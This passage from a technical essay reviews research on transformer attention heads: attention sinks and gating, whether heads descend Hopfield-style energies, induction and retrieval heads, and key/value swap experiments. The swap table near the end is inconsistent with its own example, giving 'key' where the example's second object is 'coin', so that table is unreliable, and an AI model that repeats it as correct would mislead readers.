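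The gates had to respond to the text. Learned gates that were the same for every input left the sink ratio between 41% and 44%, and gates that depended only on position left it at 41.1%. A gate calculated from the current token's identity alone left it at 31.1%. In Guo and colleagues' toy task, the current character is enough to decide whether the head should be active, but in a real model the decision evidently depends on context too. A single gate shared by all the heads at a token still left the ratio at 31.2%, presumably because different heads need to be off at different times.

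These results support the idea that sinks act as gates, but "no match" can mean two things. Either no key in the text matches the head's query, or the current token doesn't need the head. A Qwen-style gate doesn't use the keys, so it can't directly check for a match. It uses only the information at the current position, including whatever earlier layers have gathered there. Since such gates remove most sinks, many sinks may occur because the current token doesn't need the head. The toy model works this way, since a trigger always has a character before it to copy and the sinks therefore don't come from failed matches. So does BERT's verb-finding head, which attends to the separator at words that aren't nouns.

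The learned number in GPT-OSS works more like a test for a match, because its attention weight depends on the scores of all the other keys. An experimenter could tell the two cases apart in an ordinary model by keeping the current token the same and removing its match from the earlier text. If the weight then moved to the first token, the head would have been searching for a match. Induction heads are good candidates for this test because they often attend to the first token when the current token has no earlier copy.

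Fu and colleagues found no first-token sink in the attention maps they plotted for models with either kind of switch. However, they note that the first token still receives substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, which has a learned sink number. This may be because the learned number is the same for every query in a head, whereas the first token's score can vary with the query. The first token could then provide an adjustable threshold on top of the fixed one. Fu and colleagues also note that hidden sinks could form in models with explicit gates, at any token with a large weight and a small value.

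Learned sink numbers create another problem for the 90% count. If the extra term takes 0.85 of the weight, the real tokens share only 0.15 and cannot reach 0.90. Rescaling their weights to sum to 1 makes the count possible, but the same behaviour would then look like class I in GPT-OSS and class II or IV in Llama.

Removing the sink doesn't make the dormant heads active. Fu and colleagues averaged each head's gate over many tokens, using 1 − A_0 for models without an explicit gate, and found a few very active heads and many quiet ones in all three designs. In ordinary models, A_0 is the attention to the first token, so this measure has the weaknesses that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues identified. But the same imbalance appeared in Qwen3-Next, whose explicit gates can be measured without relying on the first token. In the two-billion-parameter models that Fu and colleagues trained, mostly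 the same heads were active on every dataset.

Unlike the Llama 2 head that becomes active on code, a head that is quiet on every dataset may simply have learned little. Fu and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a training penalty for uneven use of heads. The penalty raised the average benchmark score of their two-billion-parameter models from 45.46 to 46.83 with ordinary attention and from 46.30 to 47.70 with gates. The gains are small, but they suggest that some heads are dormant because of how training distributed the work among heads, rather than because the text contains nothing they respond to.

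## Do trained heads descend an energy?

The strongest claim about retrieval is that a head descends an energy towards a stored pattern. This can only apply to heads that read ordinary tokens, because a head that puts its weight on a sink has no stored pattern to recover. Few studies have measured an energy in trained models, and most of those did not measure the energy of a single head.

### What one would have to measure

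In a head, the stored patterns are the keys k_1 to k_n and the state is the query q. The energy of a modern Hopfield network is then

$$E(q)=\tfrac12\|q\|^2-\frac1\beta\log\sum_j e^{\beta k_j^{\top}q}$$

where β sets how sharp the softmax is (1/√d_k in a transformer). Ramsauer and colleagues proved that replacing q with the softmax-weighted average of the keys never raises this energy. Since that is true of random keys too, checking it on BERT would reveal nothing about training.

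A trained head writes averaged values, not averaged keys, so an informative test has to use the head's actual output. An experimenter could take the residual stream vector before and after adding that output, turn both into queries with the head's query matrix, and compare their energies with the keys held fixed. They could then run the head again from the new query and see whether it returns to the same token.

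A head can pass the second check without having an attractor. The head adds its output to the residual stream, so the new query still contains the old one, and a dormant head, which hardly changes the query, would return to the same token every time. Better evidence of an attractor would be that the token's attention weight grows with each step and that a slightly damaged query ends at the same token. Nobody appears to have published this test for the heads of a trained language model.

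### The weights that an energy requires

A head's attention scores determine which direction is downhill. In the notation of the QK and OV circuits, the log-sum part of the energy falls fastest if the vector x_i moves along the first of these sums, while the head actually writes the second:

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{QK}\,x_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

A head's output and the energy's downhill direction point the same way for every input only if W_OV equals W_QK, up to a positive factor. In *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization*, Xu, Couturier and colleagues (2026) meet this condition by using one matrix for both keys and values, and another for both queries and outputs. BERT, GPT-2 and Llama learn all four matrices separately. Llama also rotates its queries and keys according to their positions, which makes an energy harder to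 define, as Xu and colleagues note.

Even these constraints wouldn't make a head approach a stored pattern. The energy Xu and colleagues use has no minimum because it leaves out the term ½‖q‖². Without that term, lengthening a vector in the right direction always lowers the energy.

Key-value lookup conflicts with the constraint because it can require W_QK and W_OV to differ, as in the quotation-mark head, which matches on one feature and writes another. A head that doesn't meet the constraint might still lower the energy, since a small enough step does so whenever it points less than 90 degrees from the direction of steepest descent. One could test this by measuring the cosine between the two sums for every head and token. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-entry residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, so values well above that would suggest that training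 had aligned the two sums.

### An energy for whole layers

The broadest measurements come from a 2026 series on the online forum LessWrong, which tests a theory by Geshkovski and colleagues. The theory treats tokens as points on a sphere. In each layer, every token moves towards a weighted average of all the tokens, with more weight on those that already point in a similar direction. The tokens gather into clusters, which slowly merge until all the tokens coincide. For n token vectors x_i, each scaled to length 1, the theory's energy is

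$$E_\beta=\frac{1}{2\beta n^2}\sum_{i,j}e^{\beta x_i^{\top}x_j}$$

The sign convention is the opposite of Hopfield's, so this energy should rise at every layer. For example, with two tokens and β = 1, the energy falls from 1.24 to 1.09 if their cosine similarity drops from 0.8 to 0.5. This can't happen in the theory, where tokens can only attract one another.

*Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, the first post, covers seven trained models: four sizes of GPT-2, BERT, and two sizes of ALBERT, a relative of BERT that applies the same layer repeatedly. The texts ranged from about 23 to 512 tokens and included English and French prose, Python code and LaTeX. The experiments used β values of 0.1, 1, 2 and 5. A layer counted as a violation if the energy fell by more than 0.1%.

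The energy ended higher than it began, but it dropped at least once in every run, which breaks the theory's rule. The result is firmest at moderate β. An earlier version of the test used a fixed threshold that could count rounding errors as drops when β was large, and the check with the 0.1% threshold was unfinished. The post doesn't give the sizes of the drops. A single small drop among 48 layers would break the rule, so the count alone doesn't show how far the models depart from the theory.

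A follow-up, *transformers resist their own architecture*, shows a larger departure from the steady rise in energy that the theory predicts. With β at 1, the energy in trained GPT-2 Large fell through most of the layers and recovered only near the end. It rose steadily in a copy with random weights scaled to the same norms as the trained ones. The first post reports a similar contrast in how close the tokens get. About 75% of token pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 in the untrained GPT-2 Large, compared with at most 16% in the trained one. The predicted rise is therefore more typical of random weights, and training seems to counteract it.

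### Why this doesn't settle the question for single heads

Geshkovski and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the query, key and value maps are all identities, so the head compares and averages tokens without transforming them. *yet another training metric* (2025) adds that the theory keeps the parameters the same in every layer, and argues that such assumptions greatly weaken the results. With identity maps, W_QK and W_OV are equal and a head can only pull tokens together. If the value map were minus the identity, the same head would push them apart. The LessWrong series suggests that negative eigenvalues in the trained value matrices may cause the drops, but the first post doesn't test this. A test would need to examine the whole OV circuit, because the output matrix can reverse the direction again.

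Individual heads could still descend energies of their own even though the all-pairs energy fails. Each value in the series is computed from the token vectors after a whole layer, when every head and the feed-forward network have acted. It also compares the complete vectors, but each head matches on only a few of their directions. Finally, all the tokens move at once, whereas the stored patterns in a Hopfield network stay fixed while the state moves.

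Suppose a head at "sat" brings its query closer to the key of "cat", which lowers the head's own energy. The all-pairs energy can still rise if the feed-forward network then moves other tokens apart. Even if the all-pairs energy fell in every layer, that wouldn't be evidence of retrieval, because random weights can produce the same result.

### An effective energy for each head in GPT-2

Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, do work head by head. They follow Huo and Johnson, who compare tokens to interacting magnetic spins, and build an energy for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. For a pair of tokens, the energy is

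$$H(x_i,x_j)=-\frac{x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

which is the attention score with its sign reversed. Every head has an energy in this sense, including an untrained one. Bhattacharjee and Lee don't measure whether anything descends it. They test whether a calculation for one head can predict which answer the full model prefers.

They wrote 20 factual prompts, such as "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Germany is", and gave each a right and a wrong continuation ("Berlin" and "Rome"). For each head, they computed the output at the last token and took its dot product with the difference between the two candidates' vectors. This gives the predicted logit gap, which is how much that head alone would favour the right answer. They compared it with the gap between the two candidates' scores in the full model. As they describe it, the calculation starts from the original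 token vectors even for heads in later layers, whose real inputs also contain what earlier layers have added.

The strongest correlation was about −0.70, for head L3H5. The minus sign means that this head tended to push against the answer the model favoured. In the Germany example, its predicted gap was −0.195, in favour of Rome. The −0.70 correlation is for this head alone, picked because its correlation was the strongest, although the study's abstract can give the impression that it covers all 144 heads.

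L3H5's correlation isn't very surprising with 20 prompts and 144 heads to choose from. If no head had any real relation to the answers, the strongest correlation would typically be about 0.6, positive or negative. The chance of finding one as strong as L3H5's would be about 10%, treating the heads as independent. A fairer test would choose the head on these prompts and then measure its correlation on new ones.

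The ablation doesn't support the prediction either. Bhattacharjee and Lee used one prompt, "Lions are carnivores. Cows are", for which GPT-2 wrongly scores "omnivores" 0.85 higher than "herbivores". If L3H5 were suppressing the right answer, removing it should have narrowed this gap, but the gap widened slightly to 0.88. Removing L0H0, a control head with a low correlation, widened it to 1.72. They reasonably conclude that many heads jointly determine the answer, but this leaves the energy with little predictive success.

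### When one step is better than many

An energy does describe a trained attention layer well in a much simpler setting. Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (*In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, 2025) trained a single layer to estimate a clean vector from a noisy copy of it and a set of other clean vectors from the same source.

In the simplest case, the clean vectors lie in a flat subspace that changes from prompt to prompt. If they have variance σ₀² in each direction of the subspace and the noise has variance σ_Z² in every direction, the estimate with the lowest average squared error is

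$$\hat x=\frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2+\sigma_Z^2}\,P\tilde x$$

where x̃ is the noisy vector and P projects it onto the subspace. The projection removes the noise that points out of the subspace. The fraction then shrinks what is left, because some of that is noise too. The layer isn't told the subspace, but it can approximate the answer from L clean vectors X_t:

$$\hat x\approx\frac{1}{(\sigma_0^2+\sigma_Z^2)\,L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}X_t\,(X_t^{\top}\tilde x)$$

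This is attention without the softmax.

Smart and colleagues set σ₀² to 2 and σ_Z² to 1, so the fraction is 2/3. As a small example, let the subspace be the horizontal axis of a plane, with clean vectors at 1, −1, 1.73 and −1.73, whose squares average 2. If the noisy vector is (3, 1.5), the sum is (24, 0). Dividing by 3 × 4 gives (2, 0), which is two-thirds of the projection (3, 0).

The same calculation is one gradient step, of size 1/3, on the energy

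$$E(s)=\tfrac32\|s\|^2-\frac{1}{2L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}(X_t^{\top}s)^2$$

starting from the noisy vector. Nothing prevents further steps, and each one multiplies the estimate by another 2/3. The last column below gives the average squared error over all possible clean vectors and noise, assuming that the context is long enough to identify the subspace.

| Steps | Estimate | Energy | Average squared error |
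|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1.5) | 7.88 | 2.00 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | (1.33, 0) | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 3 | (0.89, 0) | 0.40 | 1.08 |
| Many | (0, 0) | 0 | 2.00 |

The energy falls at every step, but the error is lowest after the first. Continuing until the energy reaches its minimum gives zero for every query, and the average error is then no lower than if the noise had been left in.

The experiment used vectors with 16 entries, eight-dimensional subspaces and a context of 500 clean vectors. Starting from random weights, the layer reached the lowest possible error. Its two combined matrices were close to multiples of the identity, and the product of the two scaling factors was 0.327, compared with a theoretical value of 1/3. A layer with a softmax did about as well.

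For clean vectors on a sphere, the best estimate uses the softmax, and the matching energy is essentially the Hopfield one. Smart and colleagues illustrate this with 20 clean points on a circle. One step down this energy gives the estimate the trained layer would produce, while 50 steps can end at a distant minimum that no longer depends on the query.

More steps make the estimate worse because the context usually doesn't contain the clean version of the new vector. The best estimate is an average over all the clean vectors it could have been, so settling on one stored vector loses information. Retrieving a stored vector would be right if the context held an exact copy of the target and the noise were small, but even then one step of a sharp softmax comes close to that copy.

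This result removes one objection to describing heads as Hopfield memories, which is that a transformer applies each head only once and so seems to stop before the memory has finished retrieving. A single step can be the best use of an energy surface. The result also weakens the strongest claim, because this layer lowers the energy without recovering a stored pattern.

The result may not carry over to language models. Smart and colleagues chose tasks that one layer could solve, and training produced matrices close to those an energy requires. They cite Trockman and Kolter (2023) for the observation that heads in ordinary trained transformers sometimes have similar matrices, but this observation doesn't establish how many heads do. It is also an open question whether several layers of a transformer can act as successive steps on one energy.

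ALBERT gives a rough idea of what repetition does in a trained language model. Its base version normally applies its layer 12 times, after which almost no token pairs have a cosine similarity above 0.9. When the LessWrong experiments kept applying the layer, nearly all pairs exceeded 0.9 by about the 24th round, so the extra rounds erased the differences between tokens instead of restoring each token to its own pattern. Tokens in the larger version converged much more slowly, with under 30% of pairs above 0.9 after 48 rounds. In both versions, the keys change along with the queries and the feed-forward network acts in every round, so the growing similarity can't be attributed to the energy of any one head.

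## Do heads find their target by content? Induction and retrieval heads

A head can find its target by content without minimizing an energy function. The best-documented example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Retrieval heads appear to do something similar in long documents, though we know less about how they find what they read.

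### The induction circuit

Suppose a text reads "A B C A", where each letter stands for any token, and a model has to predict the next token. If the text is repeating, the next token is B. Predicting it takes two heads in different layers.

1. At every position, a previous-token head in an early layer reads the token just before and writes its identity to the residual stream. At B's position it writes A. It uses different directions from the ones that hold the position's own token, so the position now carries both facts.
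2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer turns the current token into a query. Its keys come from the directions the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at B's position encodes A and matches the query.
3. The induction head's OV circuit reads the directions that hold each position's own token. It therefore copies B, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

| Position | Key (the token before) | Match with the query "A" | Value (the token here) |
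|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no | A |
| 2 | A | yes | B |
| 3 | B | no | C |
| 4 | C | no | A |

This is lookup by key. The key at position 2 holds one token and the value holds another. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that the identity of the attended token hardly affects where the head reads. If keys and values were the same vectors, as in the strict Hopfield case, the query "A" would find the earlier A and return A. The circuit also works on pairs of random tokens that never occurred together in training, so the pair must come from the text, not the weights.

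After the model writes B, the next query is "B" and the head finds C, as expected from repeated lookup rather than an attractor.

The key has to be computed from an earlier layer's output because an attention score depends only on the residual stream at the two positions involved. In the first layer, the vector at B's position contains nothing about neighbouring tokens, so its key is the same whether or not A came before it. An ordinary one-layer transformer therefore can't form an induction head.

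GPT-2 seems to have a second way of doing this, which Olsson and colleagues call pointer arithmetic. At the second A, a head in an earlier layer finds the first A by content and copies its position, which is 1. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one in its query and reads whatever is at position 2, so it finds B by position. The repeat-detecting heads that Balogh found in GPT-2 small might be used for the first step, if their values pass on the position of the earlier copy.

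### Two scores on repeated random tokens

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. In ordinary text, a head could attend to a plausible next word without using the repetition, and random tokens prevent this.

The prefix-matching score is the average share of a head's attention weight that goes to the token induction would predict. If N different tokens fill positions 1 to N and then occur again in the same order, it is

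$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_{N+i,\;i+1}$$

where A is the attention weight from the current position to the one after the earlier copy. This is much the same quantity as Mistry and colleagues' score at lag 1. The copying score measures how much the head's output raises the model's score for the token it attends to. An induction head needs to do well on both.

In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores but negative copying scores. Like induction heads, these heads find the token that would come next if the text repeated itself, but they make the model less likely to predict it.

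A high prefix-matching score doesn't prove that a head finds its target by content. In the test above, the target is always N − 1 positions back, so a head that always read at that distance would score perfectly whatever the tokens were. Repeating the test with sequences of different lengths would reveal such a head.

Small prefix-matching scores are even weaker evidence, because untrained heads can have them as soon as information about the previous token is available. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes an experiment with a partly trained model that had previous-token heads but no strong prefix-matching heads up to its fourth layer. The researchers copied that layer's output into a model with random weights, and the highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads whose scores rose were also among the top five prefix-matching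 heads at the end of ordinary training, which suggests that training strengthens a tendency some heads have by chance.

### Do induction heads explain learning from context?

Olsson and colleagues wanted to show that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, by which they mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They studied 34 models, from one-layer transformers up to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They offered six lines of evidence and rated each one for small and large models. These are their ratings for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning:

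| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same time in training | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| A change of architecture shifts both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | strong, causal | medium, causal | – |
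| The same heads also match abstract patterns | – | – | plausibility |
| The weights explain how the heads work | weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones in training | – | – | analogy |

Olsson and colleagues found that heads with high prefix-matching scores form in the same narrow window of training in which in-context learning improves. They measured in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Early in training, the drop was less than 0.15 nats. Within the window it rose to about 0.4, which means that the correct token gets roughly 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The drop then stayed at about that level for the rest of training, in models of very different sizes. One-layer models did not form these heads and did not develop much in-context learning.

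Changes in the models' predictions of single tokens also fit induction. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had occurred once. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always come before "Dursley" until then and an induction head would predict "Dursley" again.

But several things could happen in that window. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model might learn the general ability to combine heads across layers, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms that improve prediction. They had at most 15 snapshots of training for the large models, so a match in timing is weaker evidence there.

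To intervene, they changed the architecture so that a head could build the necessary key by itself. Each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before:

$$k_j'=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets α, and σ keeps the mixing fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is 0.1, the key at B's position is nine-tenths A's key, so a query for A will match it without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed the sudden improvement in in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This confirms that the missing key was holding back the one-layer models. The result is weak evidence about large models, which have many layers in which to build keys and could also rely on other mechanisms.

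The strongest evidence comes from removing heads. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, while removing most other heads increased measured in-context learning. This increase happens because some tokens are predictable both from general knowledge of language and from repetition. Damaging the general knowledge leaves more for repetition to contribute, which widens the gap between early and late tokens.

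In small models with feed-forward layers, removing a head can also disturb the layers that process its output, which makes the size of the effect harder to interpret. Removing one induction head in a six-layer model even had the opposite effect on in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their large models, partly because the compute needed to remove every head in turn grows faster than model size.

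Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the mechanism more directly in a replication published with the paper. He replaced the attention weights of heads in two-layer attention-only models with idealised patterns and measured how much of the damage from removing each head this repaired. For the previous-token head, always attending one position back repaired 99%. For the induction head, he used a rule that attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token, and also to the first token. This repaired about 65%, and extending the rule to matches of two tokens in a row repaired another 10%.

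One of the two heads works purely by position. The other mostly follows a content rule, and the first token presumably serves as the sink when there is no match. About a quarter of the second head's effect is still unexplained.

### Matching things that are only similar

Olsson and colleagues also found induction heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that match similar tokens rather than identical ones. One of them, given the same sentence in English, French and German, attends to the word in the earlier languages that should come next in the translation. It matches by meaning even where the word order differs.

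Another head reads lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon of a new line, about 65% of its attention goes to earlier lines of the same category, compared with about 25% if it chose earlier lines at random. The head often skips a line that shares a word with the current one but belongs to a different category.

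Both heads also pass the test on random tokens. The translation head has a prefix-matching score of 0.85 and the category head 0.94, compared with 0.75 for a head that does plain copying. So the same head can match identical tokens when the text repeats and related ones when it doesn't. Olsson and colleagues compare this to a nearest-neighbour search, which is close to what people usually mean by associative recall. They suggest that the generalisation comes largely from earlier layers, which give related words similar vectors. A head could then use the same simple comparison in both cases.

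The translation head has a copying score of only 0.20. It often attends to the right foreign word without directly raising the probability of the translation, probably because later layers must still process its output. A low copying score can therefore mean either that a head does nothing useful with its target or that it passes on something other than the next token.

These are selected examples from one model, without ablations. They show that large models contain heads that search by content in quite flexible ways, but not how much of the model's in-context learning depends on those heads.

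### The challenge from function-vector heads

In-context learning can also mean, more narrowly, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. If a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short" and then gives "big", the model should answer "small". That word isn't in the prompt, so an induction head that copies tokens can't supply it.

Function-vector heads may do this job. Their combined output carries a summary of the task, such as "give the opposite", which later layers apply to the new word. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed induction heads and function-vector heads from a range of language models and compared how much performance fell. Few-shot performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models.

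This is a serious problem for the claim that induction heads drive most in-context learning in large models, where Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence and analogy. It is compatible with their ablations in small models. They measured loss on ordinary text, where names and phrases often recur and copying helps. Few-shot tasks often require working out an answer instead, so a head can be very important for predicting ordinary text but not for these tasks.

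It also doesn't contradict the lookup account of induction heads, since a head can find B by its key whether or not the model needs that head for few-shot tasks. How function-vector heads work is still an open question, and ablation can't distinguish between two possibilities. The heads might match keys in the examples and read values that describe the relation between each pair, which would be lookup with more abstract contents. They might also average over all the examples, which would suit a summary of the task well.

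Results from HAPAX, a training method that doesn't directly reward copying from context, further weaken the link between copying and induction heads. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that under HAPAX the sudden changes in training disappeared, while prefix matching persisted in weaker form. One proposed reason is that models need information about the previous token for other purposes, such as joining pieces of a word. Later heads may then use that information to match prefixes. Finding prefix-matching heads in a model is therefore not enough to show that their purpose is copying.

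### Retrieval heads in long documents

Researchers usually test recall from long texts by hiding a short statement, the needle, in a long stretch of unrelated text, the haystack, and asking about it. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, used this test to find the heads that copy the answer. As Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the criterion in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, a head retrieves at a given step if its largest attention weight is on a token in the needle and the model then writes that same token. Wu and colleagues score each head by dividing the number of these steps by the length of the needle, so a head that scores 0.5 has retrieved half of the needle's tokens. They found that only a small set of heads behaves this way on average.

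Lin and colleagues looked at single steps instead of averages. Their needle was "The magic word is" followed by a long random identifier, newly generated so that no model could have memorised it. The table gives the number of heads that met the criterion at each step. Its last two columns give estimates, based on the overlaps Lin and colleagues report, of how many of those heads also belong to a fixed list of the 20 or 100 heads that retrieve most often.

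| Model | Heads in total | Retrieving at an average step | Retrieving at least once | In the fixed top 20 | In the fixed top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 13.0 | 238 | 66% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 9.7 | 149 | 73% | over 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20.2 | 415 | 63% | 91% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 6.2 | 172 | 73% | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 | 176 | 66% | 99% |

On average, fewer than 2% of a model's heads retrieve at a given step. The set of retrieving heads changes a lot from token to token, and between 11% and 36% of the heads retrieve at least once over a whole set of answers.

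The active heads mostly rotate within a fixed pool that is larger than 20 heads but smaller than the whole model. Lin and colleagues argue instead that even a longer fixed list leaves out most of the active heads. They cite the Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either), which falls from 0.35 to 0.12 in Llama-3.1-8B when the list grows from 20 heads to 100. But with about 13 active heads and a list of 100, the average similarity can't exceed 0.13 even if every active head is on the list. The measured 0.12 is close to that maximum, so the longer list includes most of the active heads.

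### What happens when the heads are masked

To test whether the active heads matter, Lin and colleagues ran the model normally at each step, noted which heads were retrieving, and discarded the resulting token. They then reran the step with those heads masked. For comparison, they masked the same number of heads on average, chosen either from the fixed list or at random.

In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the active heads made recall fail at nearly every document length and needle position, while the other two kinds of masking caused failures at only some. In documents of 5,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 100% to zero as the number of masked active heads rose to 20. When at least five active heads were masked, between 4.5 and 7 heads from the fixed top 20 that had not been retrieving began to retrieve during the answer, but this didn't restore the answer.

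So the model needs these heads to copy the identifier, but the comparison may overstate how special they are. Lin and colleagues chose the active heads because they had found the right token at that step, whereas a fixed list will always include some heads that were doing something else. The number of active heads also varies widely between steps, so masking all of them removes more heads when more are at work, while the control removes the same number each time. The accuracy measure counts an answer as correct only if the whole identifier is right. If the identifier has 20 tokens and the masked model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will reproduce all of them in only 12% of attempts.

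Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages. Since the answer needn't be a copied token, they scored each head by the share of its attention on the relevant facts, after excluding the first and most recent tokens. Masking the active heads again did the most harm. This score can overrate dormant heads, since a head with 99% of its weight on the sink and 0.6% on the relevant facts would score 0.6.

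### Stable scores and changing heads

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, seem to contradict Lin and colleagues. They report that each head's retrieval score stays nearly the same from one document to another in two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters, so that a single long text is enough to sort the heads. They place the same short passage at the beginning and end of a long document and compute

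$$R_h=\frac{1}{|\text{later}|}\sum_{t\in\text{later}}\;\sum_{j\in\text{earlier}}A_h(t,j)$$

where A_h(t, j) is the head's attention weight from a token in the later copy to a token in the earlier one. Most heads scored low. The high scores belonged to a small group, almost all of it in the second half of the model.

Both findings can be true, because R_h is an average over a passage and Lin and colleagues recorded single steps. For example, if one head finds the odd-numbered tokens of a ten-token needle and another finds the even-numbered ones, both heads average 0.5 in every document, yet the active head changes at every step.

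The single-step criterion also exaggerates the changes. A head that puts 0.40 of its weight on the right needle token and 0.39 on the first token of the text counts as retrieving. If the two weights were swapped, it would not count, although its output and R_h would barely change.

The scores also measure different behaviour. Zhou and colleagues count attention to any token in the earlier passage. A head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token, instead of the token after it, could therefore get the maximum score on their measure. It would score zero on Lin and colleagues' measure, because the token it attends to isn't the one the model writes next.

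The two findings would conflict if a head ranked high in one document and low in another under the same score. Neither study reports a figure that shows whether this happens. Zhou and colleagues call the scores highly consistent but give no correlation between documents, and they tested two closely related models. Lin and colleagues estimated pools that suggest stability, but they always used a needle of the same form.

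Their comparison on HotpotQA gives some idea of how much the step-by-step changes matter in practice. They used five heads to select which parts of the context the model could see. For Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 0.559 when they chose the heads anew each time and 0.510 with five fixed retrieval heads. Random heads gave about 0.37. In Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads did better, and in the other three models the difference was small. With ten heads, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.388 with changing heads and 0.377 with fixed ones. Most of the benefit over random heads thus came from knowing which heads tend to retrieve.

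Zhou and colleagues' own experiments support a fixed division too. They gave about 15% of the heads full access to the text and limited the rest to the first four tokens and the most recent 8,192. After brief further training, the model scored 85.5 on a benchmark with texts of 64,000 tokens, compared with 86.2 for the original. RazorAttention, an older method that divides the heads in a similar way but needs no further training, scored 85.1. When only 10% of the heads had full access, accuracy on a set of maths questions fell from 88.2% to 79.3%, so the heads that need distant tokens are a small group, but probably more than 10% of the total.

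Even within this group, heads differ greatly in how many tokens they attend to. In a text of 64,000 tokens, one retrieval head placed 90% of its attention weight on 21 tokens, while another spread the same share over 24,621. By Ramsauer and colleagues' fractions, the first head would be in class IV on this text and the second in class II. The number also depends on the query. At the word "Galápagos" in a long passage, attention spread over about 8,000 related tokens, while for a question about a needle, two tokens received 96.6% of the weight. A head may be searching by content in both cases, but only the needle question resembles the recall of a single item, because the output at "Galápagos" is a blend of thousands of values.

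### What a copying score can't show

Lin and colleagues put the needle at different depths in documents of different lengths, and the retrieving heads still found it. These heads therefore don't always read at a fixed place or distance. This is good evidence that something in the model searches by content, but it doesn't show which head does this.

Once the model has written the first few characters of a long identifier, an induction head can match them to the needle and copy the rest without using the question. Only the start of the identifier requires the model to connect "What is the magic word?" to the sentence that contains the answer. A score averaged over the whole needle therefore mostly measures induction, and a head could score highly without having used the question to find the needle. Scoring the first token separately would help distinguish heads that find the needle from heads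 that only continue copying it.

A head can also get its target from another head. In the pointer-arithmetic version of induction, an earlier head finds the repeated token and the later head only follows a position. The later head gets high prefix-matching and copying scores in both versions, so the scores can't show whether the key holds the preceding token or the query holds a position. Changing only the information about the preceding token in B's key would move the attention in the first case but not in the second. The same ambiguity arises when a model has to track which property belongs to which person or object.

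Copying scores don't reliably show where the information came from or how the head found it. A score counts a success when a head's largest attention weight falls on the token that the model writes next, even if the head's value vector is close to zero and other heads supplied the answer. Earlier layers may also have copied the needed fact to another position, such as the end of a sentence. Both scores would miss a head that retrieves the fact from there, because it appears to attend to the wrong token.

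## Swapping keys and values to test for lookup

An experimenter can replace a head's keys and leave its values unchanged, or the reverse. These swaps can help show how the head selects a token to attend to and what information it takes from that token.

### What each swap should do

A model should continue the text "The box holds the pen, the bag holds the coin. The box holds the" with "pen". Suppose one head supplies the answer by lookup. Its query at the last position represents "box". At "pen", its key also represents "box", because an earlier layer has copied the container there, and its value represents "pen". At "coin", its key represents "bag" and its value represents "coin".

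The table shows what happens if we swap vectors between these two positions. For comparison, it includes a head that always reads the position of "pen", whatever the keys are.

| Exchanged | Where the lookup head reads | Answer from the lookup head | Answer from the fixed-place head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | position of "pen" | pen | pen |
| Keys | position of "key" | key | pen |
| Values | position of "pen" | key | key |
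| Keys and values | position of "key" | pen | key |

In the last row, the lookup head shifts its attention to the other position and retrieves the value for "pen" from there, because the value moved with its key. A head that averages the two objects equally would give the same output in all four rows.

As with the earlier swap of "cat" and "The", the formula gives the results for a single head, and an experiment is needed only to find the model's final answer. Swapping both keys and values only reorders the terms of a sum, even in an untrained head.

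The table also can't show whether the head matches by content or by order. If the query stood for "first object" and the keys for "first" and "second", the head would behave exactly like the lookup head. Distinguishing the two cases requires a different kind of swap.

### Swapping between prompts

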